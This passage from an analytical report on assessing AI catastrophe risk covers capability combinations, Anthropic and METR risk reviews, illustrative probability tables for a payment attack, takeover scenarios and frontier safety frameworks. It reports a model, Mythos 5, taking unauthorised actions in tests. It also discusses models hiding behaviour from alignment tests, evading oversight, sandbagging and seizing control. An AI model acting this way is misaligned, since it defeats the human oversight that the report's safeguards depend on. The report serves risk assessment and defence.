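- The training of the current models is unlikely to have produced misalignment that stayed hidden until the models were in use.
- The company's alignment tests gave misalignment many chances to appear.

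The second argument is the weakest, because misalignment that arises by accident may look different from misalignment that researchers create on purpose. Anthropic itself became less confident in this argument after the attack on Hugging Face.

Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out, because no set of tests can cover every situation. Here Anthropic also relies on its judgment that current models can't get right the many things needed to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes. The same reasoning about combinations applies to human attackers, and it will become weaker as models improve.

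Researchers disagree about whether more of the risk comes from AI systems with consistently harmful goals or from systems that misbehave only rarely. In an informal exchange, RohanS (2026, *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*) suggested that the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment could exceed 10 per cent even if AI systems behaved as intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that systems with consistently harmful goals probably account for most of the danger, but that rare bad behaviour makes such systems considerably more likely to arise. If rare misbehaviour is the main danger, a good average score on alignment tests is weak evidence of safety.

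Anthropic's own risk ratings rose during 2026. In February, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the rating one step, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments would probably still support "very low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company disclosed but complained that it conceded objections without changing its conclusions.

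METR reviewed two parts of the report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could examine the reasoning but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, this time with extensive access to private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The dispute was therefore about the models' capability to speed up AI research, not about whether they were misaligned.

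### Harm without a harmful aim

Faster AI research could be dangerous even if every system did what its users asked. It could give one company or country a sudden advantage, or produce new systems faster than people can learn to control them. These are structural risks, so looking for a malicious user or a misaligned system would not reveal them.

Honest mistakes don't require a harmful aim either. A bank's agent might delete the only good copy of the bank's payment records because it mistook that copy for a duplicate. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview left honest mistakes out of its definition of misalignment risk but included unintended side effects of a model's actions. The two can be hard to tell apart, since an agent that damages something while pursuing its task may not have known that it would.

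One way to test whether a harmful action came from a misunderstanding is to give the system the missing information and see whether it repeats the action. If it stops, it had probably made an honest mistake. Anthropic ran roughly this test when it edited the record of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 carried on even with clearer signs that the setting was real, so a simple misunderstanding is not a good explanation.

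An AI system needs fewer capabilities to cause harm by mistake than to carry out an attack. If it already controls something important, it can cause harm without breaking in, hiding or planning, so its permissions matter more than its capabilities. Backup copies and limits on what one agent can change help against mistakes, and also help if the agent turns out to be misaligned.

### Whether to assume a harmful aim

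Shevlane and colleagues assume a harmful aim in their rule for classifying systems as highly dangerous, whereas Anthropic tries to estimate how likely misalignment is. The choice between these approaches can determine whether a capable system counts as highly dangerous or low-risk.

The reason to assume misuse is that an AI system can have so many users. If one person in ten million wanted to cause mass deaths, a system with 500 million users would have about 50 such users. These figures are invented, but a developer can't safely assume that the true number is zero. A malicious user can also wait for a good opportunity and try again after failing.

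For misalignment, the main reason is still that it is hard to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a system better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests.

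Even good records of past behaviour are hard to interpret, because a very low average rate of harm can hide a high rate in the few situations that matter. After the incidents with Claude, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. That is roughly one serious incident in 120 million records, whereas Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one in five of AISI's attempts. These figures are compatible because most of Anthropic's records probably gave the models no opportunity for such harm, while AISI's test combined a hacking task with internet access and no cyber safeguards.

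The case against the assumption is that it treats unlikely aims as certain. A system with a one-in-ten chance of severe misalignment gets the same label as one with a one-in-a-million chance. A developer gets no credit for making its system much better aligned or for carefully vetting its users. Counting every user with bad intentions also overstates the danger, since many of them would fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

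Assuming that every user is an attacker can do harm too. The skills that help an attacker find flaws in a payment system also help the bank fix them. If a developer withholds a system because of this assumption, the bank loses a useful tool, while a well-funded attacker may find another. This harm is easy to overlook because an attack that succeeded for lack of a good defensive tool looks like any other attack.

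Assessors have more reason to assume a harmful aim when considering misuse than when considering misalignment. A system released to the public will almost certainly have some malicious users, and they will choose when to attack. Rare misbehaviour by an AI system is more likely to occur when it can do little damage. However, copies of a system share its tendencies, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave could affect thousands at once.

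An assessor can reasonably assume a harmful aim when deciding what to test, and then lower the estimate of risk based on evidence about users and alignment. That evidence should count only if it is hard to fake. For users, a company can run identity checks that are hard to cheat. Good behaviour in tests is convincing evidence of alignment only if there is separate evidence that the system can't hide what it would otherwise do. Otherwise, it is safer to keep assuming that the system could be misaligned.

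## Estimating the combined risk

Once assessors know what a route to a harm requires, who could supply it and where a harmful aim might come from, they can estimate how likely the whole combination is. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on how the parts affect one another. All the figures for the payment attack below are invented to show how the calculation works, and they do not indicate how likely such an attack is.

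### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that getting each of the payment attack's five ingredients is one step, and that a criminal group has a 50 per cent chance of success at each step. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, the steps are independent, and the group's chance of completing all five is the product of the chances for each step. The table shows how that product changes.

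| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at 50% | 0.5^5 | 3.1% |
| One step raised to 90% | 0.5^4 × 0.9 | 5.6% |
| All five steps raised to 90% | 0.9^5 | 59% |
| Four steps at 90% and one at 5% | 0.9^4 × 0.05 | 3.3% |
| The same, with outside help raising the weak step to 60% | 0.9^4 × 0.6 | 39% |

Multiplying the chance of success at any one step by some number multiplies the total by the same number. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance, the total is 3.1 per cent. Raising one of them to 90 per cent multiplies the total by 1.8, to 5.6 per cent, and raising all five multiplies it by about 19 (1.8^5). Help with a very weak step matters so much because raising its chance from 5 to 60 per cent multiplies the total by 12.

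A group that is mediocre at everything and a group with one serious weakness have almost the same chance of success here, 3.1 and 3.3 per cent. But the group with one weakness is much closer to being dangerous, because a single insider could raise its chance to 39 per cent. An assessor should therefore report the weakest step and who could strengthen it, along with the overall chance of success.

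To find the AI system's own contribution, the assessor calculates the group's chance of success with and without the system. If the group had a 50 per cent chance at each of five steps before and the system raises one step to 90 per cent, the uplift is 2.5 percentage points. If the group already had a 90 per cent chance at every step, the system did not cause its alarming 59 per cent chance of success.

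### Several attempts and several routes

A group with a 5.6 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 44 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.944^10). But many attackers will not get ten attempts. If the police had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the group for good after each failure, its overall chance of success would be only about 11 per cent.

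Attempts can also fail repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose one group in ten has a 56 per cent chance per attempt and the other nine have no chance because they lack something essential. The average is still 5.6 per cent per attempt. But a randomly chosen group has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts, since nine groups in ten fail every time.

A second route adds to the danger in a similar way. Suppose the group could also work through a dishonest employee, with a 5 per cent chance of success. If it can try both routes independently, its chance is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.944 × 0.95). If a failed attempt would expose the group, it can try only one route and will presumably pick the better, so its chance stays at 5.6 per cent. In that case, completely blocking the better route would lower the group's chance only to 5 per cent.

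AI can increase the number of attempts as well as their quality. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that estimate four effects: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a better chance of success at each step, and more damage from each successful attack. A system that let the group make ten attempts in the time one used to take could raise the group's chance of succeeding at least once from 5.6 to 44 per cent, even if it improved none of the steps. A test that measures success per attempt would not detect this increase.

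### When the steps depend on one another

Independence is often a poor assumption, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, a new AI system might be equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would give the group a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the five steps, and a weak one would give it 10 per cent. The average at each step is 50 per cent, so an assessor who assumed independence would estimate a 3.1 per cent chance of completing all five (0.5^5). The correct figure is about 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5).

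The two figures differ because success at one step is evidence about the rest. The group has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, the system is probably strong, so the chance at the second step is 82 per cent. The chances at the last three steps, each assuming success at all the earlier ones, are 89, 90 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 30 per cent.

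Average success rates on individual steps are a poor guide to the chance of completing them all. With five steps at 50 per cent each, that chance could be anything from zero to 50 per cent, depending on how the steps are related. It would be close to zero if systems that are good at hacking were usually bad at planning. Even then, combining two specialists, as with the coder and the writer, can raise the chance because each can handle steps the other can't.

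Some ingredients, such as the group's money, depend little on how good the AI system is. It therefore helps to sort the ingredients by what drives them and to estimate the total risk for a few complete cases, such as a strong system with a poor group and a weak system with a rich one. The assessor can then weight each case by its likelihood.

A Bayesian network does this more formally, using a diagram of which factors influence which and a table of probabilities for each factor. It lets an assessor update every estimate after a new test result. But the tables grow quickly. A step that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks cannot represent loops, such as attackers and defenders changing tactics in response to each other.

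### Adding the aim and the damage

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. In Murray and colleagues' method, the assessor also estimates how often attempts begin and how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a group like this one makes ten attempts, with the 44 per cent chance of success calculated earlier. The chance of a successful attack that year is 8.8 per cent. If a success would cost $100 billion, the expected damage is $8.8 billion a year. In practice, Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws from them many times to produce a range of totals.

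Misalignment needs its own calculation, because an AI system acting alone has different strengths from a criminal group. For example, it might have no accomplices to provide money. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a system would attempt the attack and a 2 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed, the risk from misalignment would be 0.02 per cent. Misuse would then account for nearly all the combined risk, but a system that could earn its own money and run for months unsupervised would need a new estimate.

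An actor's aim and its ability to carry it out are not independent either. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of success but only a 1 per cent chance of trying, while an extremist group has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of trying. Each then has a 0.6 per cent chance of causing the harm. An assessor who averaged the two chances of success (31 per cent) and the two chances of trying (15.5 per cent) and then multiplied the averages would get 4.8 per cent, eight times the correct figure for either actor.

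With misalignment, the assessor could instead underestimate the risk, because good results on alignment tests are weaker evidence when a system is better at hiding its behaviour. The assessor should estimate the chance of a harmful aim among systems as capable as this one, rather than use the average for all systems.

### The argument that one capability is enough

The calculations so far treat an AI system's capabilities as fixed, but one capability might let the system acquire the others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the example of a system that uses strong AI research skills to build social skills.

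If this is right, counting missing capabilities can be badly misleading. A system might fail every test of hacking, planning and persuasion in January and pass them all in June because it had improved itself in between. In the payment example, a single capability that raised the chance of success at each of the five steps from 50 to 90 per cent would raise the overall chance from 3 to 59 per cent.

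However, Bostrom counts a system as having a superpower in an area only if its ability there substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that could beat the best human hackers would not have a hacking superpower if banks, governments and other AI systems could still stop it together.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence always brings proportionally greater power. Bostrom had pointed to the spectacular results of the fairly small increase in brain size from other apes to humans. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a superintelligent computer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

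Readers of *Superintelligence 8* debated a narrower case, an AI system that can only trade shares but is far better at it than anyone else. One reader worried that the system could make trillions of dollars, which its owners could use to acquire other kinds of power. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting that happen. Turning one strength into another often takes time and other people's cooperation, which they may withdraw once they notice what is happening.

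These replies are weakest for AI research, because a company that uses AI to build better AI does so willingly, with its own money and computers, so no deception is needed. The resulting systems may also be better at everything else.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI.

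The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

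METR's conclusions also rest on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The data on unreleased models matter too because, as Mowshowitz observes, someone who looked only at public models could conclude that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

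Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' output has to much more than double for the overall pace of AI progress to double. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If each normally provides half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2).

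Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of the amount of work. Tripling output without extra computing power therefore takes nine times as much work. Cotra also allows for methods improving only twice as fast, which would take four times as much work. Cotra then raises the estimate from this range of four to nine to about ten, because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, had not seen the redacted evidence, and could easily be wrong about how much computing power limits research.

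If each improvement speeds up the next, progress could become much faster still. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three claims that people often treat as one: AI helps with research, better AI makes that help more valuable, and the process can keep going with little human direction. METR's assessment, published a month after their paper, is strong evidence that AI helps with research and some evidence that the help is growing, but it doesn't establish that the process could run by itself.

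Faster research would not cause a catastrophe by itself, because an attack would still need a harmful aim and access to a target. METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low despite the models' research skills. Faster research could also produce better defences and tests.

The part of Bostrom's argument that holds up is that skill at AI research should be treated differently from the other capabilities on an assessor's list. It can make every step of every route more likely, and it makes all the estimates go out of date sooner. If an assessment and the resulting safeguards take four months while important new capabilities reach users every two months, the safeguards will be designed for systems that have already been replaced. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a developer can avoid this by delaying release until the safeguards are ready, or by having safeguards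 that already cover the new capabilities.

Better tests might also give earlier warning, but METR is finding it hard to make its own tests keep up with improving models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that as public models get better at skills that matter for AI research, those skills are getting harder to measure.

### Many routes to catastrophe

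Another argument against long lists of requirements is that a catastrophe needs only one route to succeed. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, criticises the habit of discussing a single story, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sceptics can rightly say that such a detailed story is unlikely, but that is little evidence about the total risk from all routes.

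Sotala considers variations on each part of the story. The system might need only a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and be unremarkable at everything else. It might not have to escape, because its owners could release it if they wanted to make money, were confident it was safe, or were desperate. It might remain officially confined but run a company in practice, if its advice had always been right and no employee dared to overrule it.

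An AI system might also try to take control before it was likely to succeed. If rival systems were preparing to do the same, waiting could be worse for it than making an attempt with a slim chance of success. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The assessor should therefore estimate the chance of the harm, which can be much higher than the chance that the attacker achieves its goal.

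Many unlikely routes can add up to a large risk. With twenty independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.97^20). But suppose all twenty need the same rare ingredient. The attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting it, and each route then has a 60 per cent chance of success. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 5 per cent, because every route fails without the ingredient.

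Sotala's argument therefore supports looking for more routes, but it doesn't justify adding up their probabilities as if they had nothing in common. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two well-known accounts of AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith breaks existential catastrophe down into six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares lists conditions, any one of which could be enough. Both accounts are simplifications, since real disasters can involve several routes, each with several requirements.

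### A narrow skill with powerful access

One modest capability can also be enough to create extreme risk if the system has been given everything else it needs. Sotala's example is a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal, who could start a world war without any superhuman ability. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that a narrow AI capability can have serious consequences through a powerful interface, and that in a fragile network one action could start failures that keep spreading after the AI system has stopped.

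In the payment example, suppose a national payment operator lets an AI agent run its network. The agent already has access, knowledge of the system and all the computers it needs, so those three steps are certain to succeed. If the chances of staying unnoticed and of planning over weeks each remain at 50 per cent, the overall chance of success rises from 3 to 25 per cent, although the agent has no new capabilities.

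This is the form of the one-capability argument that applies most clearly to current systems. It shows that assessors can't determine how dangerous a system is from a capability test alone, because they also need to know where it will work and what it will control. It doesn't show that the other ingredients are unnecessary, since the operator provided them. Anyone who claims that one action could cause a catastrophe should be able to explain how the failures would spread and why backups wouldn't stop them.

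### Why one formula doesn't fit every route

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against what they call a "universal multiplication" of capability, autonomy, access and other factors. In such a formula, a single zero makes the whole score zero. For example, a system that could not keep running for long would appear harmless even if it could cause a disaster with one action.

The product for the payment attack avoids this problem because the list includes a step only if the attack would fail without it. That product applies only to that route, not to routes with other requirements. If a dishonest employee already has a way in, for example, the assessor should drop the step of gaining access and add the difficulty of recruiting the employee.

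Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a formula that adds the factors and their interactions and converts the result into a score between zero and one. The score can rise steeply when several factors increase together, but it never reaches zero, so it can't represent a harm that is impossible without a particular factor. They offer the formula as an illustration and have not fitted it to any data.

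Their method for calculating probabilities is safer because it doesn't assume independence. It multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that the catastrophe becomes permanent, then adds the chance of reaching the same permanent outcome another way. For the payment attack, an assessor could multiply the chance of a month-long stoppage by the chance that such a stoppage causes extreme harm, then add the chance of extreme harm from shorter, repeated stoppages.

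These conditional chances can be misleading when considered on their own. Suppose ten stoppages would occur without a new safeguard, and two of them would cause extreme harm. The safeguard prevents seven of the eight milder stoppages and one of the two extreme ones. The share of stoppages that cause extreme harm rises from a fifth to a half, even though the safeguard has halved the number of extreme cases.

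### Long chains and worst cases

Splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which made Trump's overall chance less than 2 per cent. When Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 74 per cent.

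Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. The mistake was to leave the chances of passing the later stages at 50 per cent, because a candidate who gets through four difficult stages is probably stronger than he seemed. Similarly, an AI system that helps a group through four steps is probably a strong one. People are also reluctant to give any step a chance near 100 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that they can then push the probability of anything towards zero by dividing it into enough stages.

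Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. Not dividing a plan into steps can also lead to errors. In studies of gambling and probability judgements described on fs.blog, people tended to overestimate the chance that several things would all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several would.

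Worst-case estimates can instead overstate the risk. An assessor who can't measure an ingredient may treat it as certain, which is a sensible precaution when choosing what to test. But if each step of the payment attack really has a 50 per cent chance of success, treating three of them as certain raises the estimate from 3 to 25 per cent. Assuming a harmful aim raises it further. It would be a mistake to quote the 25 per cent as the likelihood of an attack, because it depends on assumptions made only because evidence was missing.

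It is better to give two figures for the combined risk, one using the best estimate for every step and one treating the unmeasured steps as certain. If they are far apart, the assessor knows which measurements would be most useful. If even the higher figure is very low, more measurement may not be worth the effort, provided the list of routes is reasonably complete.

Nobody can check these totals against a record of past AI catastrophes, so Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models that make different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them. The table compares two safeguards against the payment attack under the two earlier models, one with independent steps and one with an AI system that is either strong or weak.

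| | Independent steps | Strong-or-weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, no new safeguard | 27% | 50% |
| Ten attempts, with the chance at one step halved | 15% | 48% |
| Only one attempt possible | 3% | 30% |

The models differ tenfold on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but in both, preventing repeated attempts works better than halving the chance at one step. An assessor could therefore recommend that safeguard with some confidence without knowing which model is right. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is harder, because an assessor might decide differently at 3 per cent than at 30 per cent. Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious, upper-bound estimates for this decision.

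## Deciding what to do about a dangerous combination

After an assessment, a developer can release the AI system, release it with restrictions, keep it inside the company, or stop work on it. It helps to choose the rule for this decision before the test results arrive, because a company that has spent heavily on a system can easily explain away a bad score.

### Three decision rules

The simplest rule sets a threshold for each capability. If a system reaches the threshold for cyber-offence, for example, the developer must add stronger safeguards, whatever the system's other scores. Everyone knows in advance what will trigger action, and testers can check each capability with existing methods. But the rule doesn't account for what the capabilities could do together.

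A developer could instead set a threshold for the whole capability profile. Under the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues, for example, a developer considers whether a system's combined capabilities would be enough for extreme harm. For the payment attack, the developer could work out the minimum levels of skill at getting in, staying unnoticed, planning and understanding payment systems that would together be enough, and act when a system reaches all four. But a profile threshold covers only the combinations that somebody has thought of, and experts still disagree about which are the worst.

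Another option is to set a limit on the estimated risk itself. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Such a limit can account for everything that affects the risk, including the number of malicious users and the quality of the safeguards.

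A limit on an attack's chance of success is hard to apply because estimates of that chance can vary widely. Two reasonable models of the payment attack put the chance that a single attempt would succeed at 3 per cent and 30 per cent. If the limit were 10 per cent, the developer could release the system under the first model but not the second, and a developer keen to release it could choose the first.

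| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each capability | Clear, and easy to test | Misses combinations |
| A threshold for the whole profile | Covers known combinations | Needs a good list of routes and many tests |
| A limit on estimated risk | Covers aims, safeguards and outside help | Depends on unreliable estimates |

The GovAI paper recommends using risk limits to set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, decisions could rely more directly on the limits. The paper also argues that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. That makes sense, because most people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in a company's decisions.

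The total risk can grow even when each system's added risk is limited. If ten companies each release a system that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, the chance rises by about ten points, though every company may have kept to its limit. Only a regulator, or companies acting together, could enforce a limit on the total.

### A system just below every threshold

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards when a system succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time at any of the four skills in the payment attack. The attackers already have the money and accounts they need. The table compares two invented systems.

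| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 79% | 85% |
| Staying unnoticed | 79% | 20% |
| Planning over weeks | 79% | 20% |
| Knowledge of the payment system | 79% | 20% |
| Reaches a threshold? | No | Yes |
| Chance of doing all four, if independent | 39% | 0.7% |

The rule restricts System B but not System A, although A is more than 50 times as likely to complete the attack. This problem remains even if the steps aren't independent. A fails at each skill 21 per cent of the time, so even if no two failures ever happened in the same attempt, it would fail at least one skill in 84 per cent of attempts and complete the attack in the other 16 per cent.

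The developer could find a better threshold by starting from a risk limit, as the GovAI paper suggests. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful attack. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a group makes one attempt, which would have a 1 per cent chance of success without AI. The system may then raise the attempt's chance of success to 6 per cent at most, because 2 per cent of the extra 5 points is 0.1 points. A system that was equally good at all four skills would reach 6 per cent at about 49 per cent on each (0.49^4 is just under 6 per cent).

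Lowering every separate threshold to 49 per cent would catch System A, but it would also catch a system that was fairly good at planning and useless at everything else. A profile threshold avoids this by requiring all four skills at once. It also has to allow for outside help. If the group can recruit an expert who supplies all the payment knowledge, the system needs only the other three skills, and about 39 per cent on each is enough to reach the same limit.

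A developer could use all three rules together, with the risk limit to set the thresholds and the profile threshold to make the decision. Thresholds for single skills take little work to check, so the developer could use them as a warning that a full assessment is due. They would have to be set well below the level at which a skill is dangerous by itself.

### What current policies say about combinations

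Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) includes some combinations in its thresholds. Google studies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm. For example, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Within one kind of risk, such a level is close to a profile threshold.

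The framework also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these combines situational awareness with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches that level when the two together are strong enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

Skill at AI research calls for extra precautions because it can lead to other dangerous capabilities. Google recommends stronger protection against theft when a model reaches one of its critical levels for AI research than when it reaches one for weapons or cyberattacks. One reason it gives is that a thief could use a model skilled at AI research to develop more powerful ones.

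However, the framework has no rule for judging the combined risk of a model that falls just short of several levels. A model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Suppose a model is just below the levels for cyberattacks, manipulation and stealth. Criminals might use it to persuade a payment company's employee to help them enter the network, and then to hide there. Google would notice the danger if its cyber scenarios included persuading an employee, but could miss it if testers looked at persuasion only when assessing manipulation. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, but each alert applies to only one level.

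OpenAI's policy is changing. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests, and undermining safeguards only as "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests and descriptions of the threat. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework.

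Several of those research categories matter mainly in combination with something else. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A system that was good at acting alone and undermining safeguards would therefore not trigger the misalignment safeguards unless it was also good at hacking.

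A single threshold can combine several capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold therefore covers finding flaws, exploiting them and working independently, but not the tools and access, which someone else must supply.

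OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three categories under separate headings.

Anthropic has thresholds for single capabilities too, such as automated AI research, but its August 2026 risk report comes closer to estimating the overall risk. The company argued that misalignment risk was low by combining evidence about capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Its first claim, that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, was about a combination of skills. The report's conclusion, a rating of "low", is easier to defend than a probability would be, but nobody can check it against a numerical limit.

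The European Union's code of practice deals with combinations most directly. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to follow it to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, defines a source of risk as a factor that might create a risk "alone or in combination with other factors". It lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances, including access to tools, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems.

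Developers who sign the code must decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. They must include a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later improves or safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This can mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model.

The code leaves each developer to explain how it judges the overall risk. It requires thresholds based on capabilities for four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers may also include propensities or risk estimates in those thresholds. One developer could therefore model how persuasion helps a cyberattack, while another could assess the two separately and assert that the total risk was acceptable. The second developer's case would be weaker, but the code has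 no formula for measuring how much weaker.

### Choosing which ingredient to remove

An attack fails if any essential ingredient is missing, so a developer or government doesn't have to remove them all. The best one to remove is the one that most routes need and attackers would find hardest to replace. The table shows what criminals would have to supply for each of three routes to the payment attack.

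| Must the attackers bring it? | Breaking in from outside | Dishonest employee | Hijacking the company's own AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at exploiting software flaws | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Ability to stay unnoticed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning over weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of the payment system | Yes | Little, as the employee has much of it | Some, as the tool may supply part |
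| Money and accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing an AI system's ability to exploit flaws would block the first route but leave the route through the employee open. All three routes need planning, but people can do that themselves, and a system that couldn't plan would be useless for much ordinary work. A criminal organisation can also usually find money without AI.

The ability to stay unnoticed looks like the best target for safeguards. Every route requires it, and a criminal can't simply buy it, because it depends on how closely the payment company watches its network. By watching more closely, the company can make it harder for every attacker to stay unnoticed, whichever AI system they use. The most effective safeguard against a dangerous combination may therefore be one that the AI developer doesn't control.

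Some safeguards work by forcing attackers to do more to cause the same harm. If banks could restore card payments within three days, attackers who wanted to stop payments for a month would have to succeed about ten times in a row against defenders who already knew about them.

### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove one capability in a dangerous combination from a model before publishing it. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as an improved version of Kimi K3 and promises to release the weights by 4 November. Weights are the files that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so Moonshot had to decide before release what the model should be able to do.

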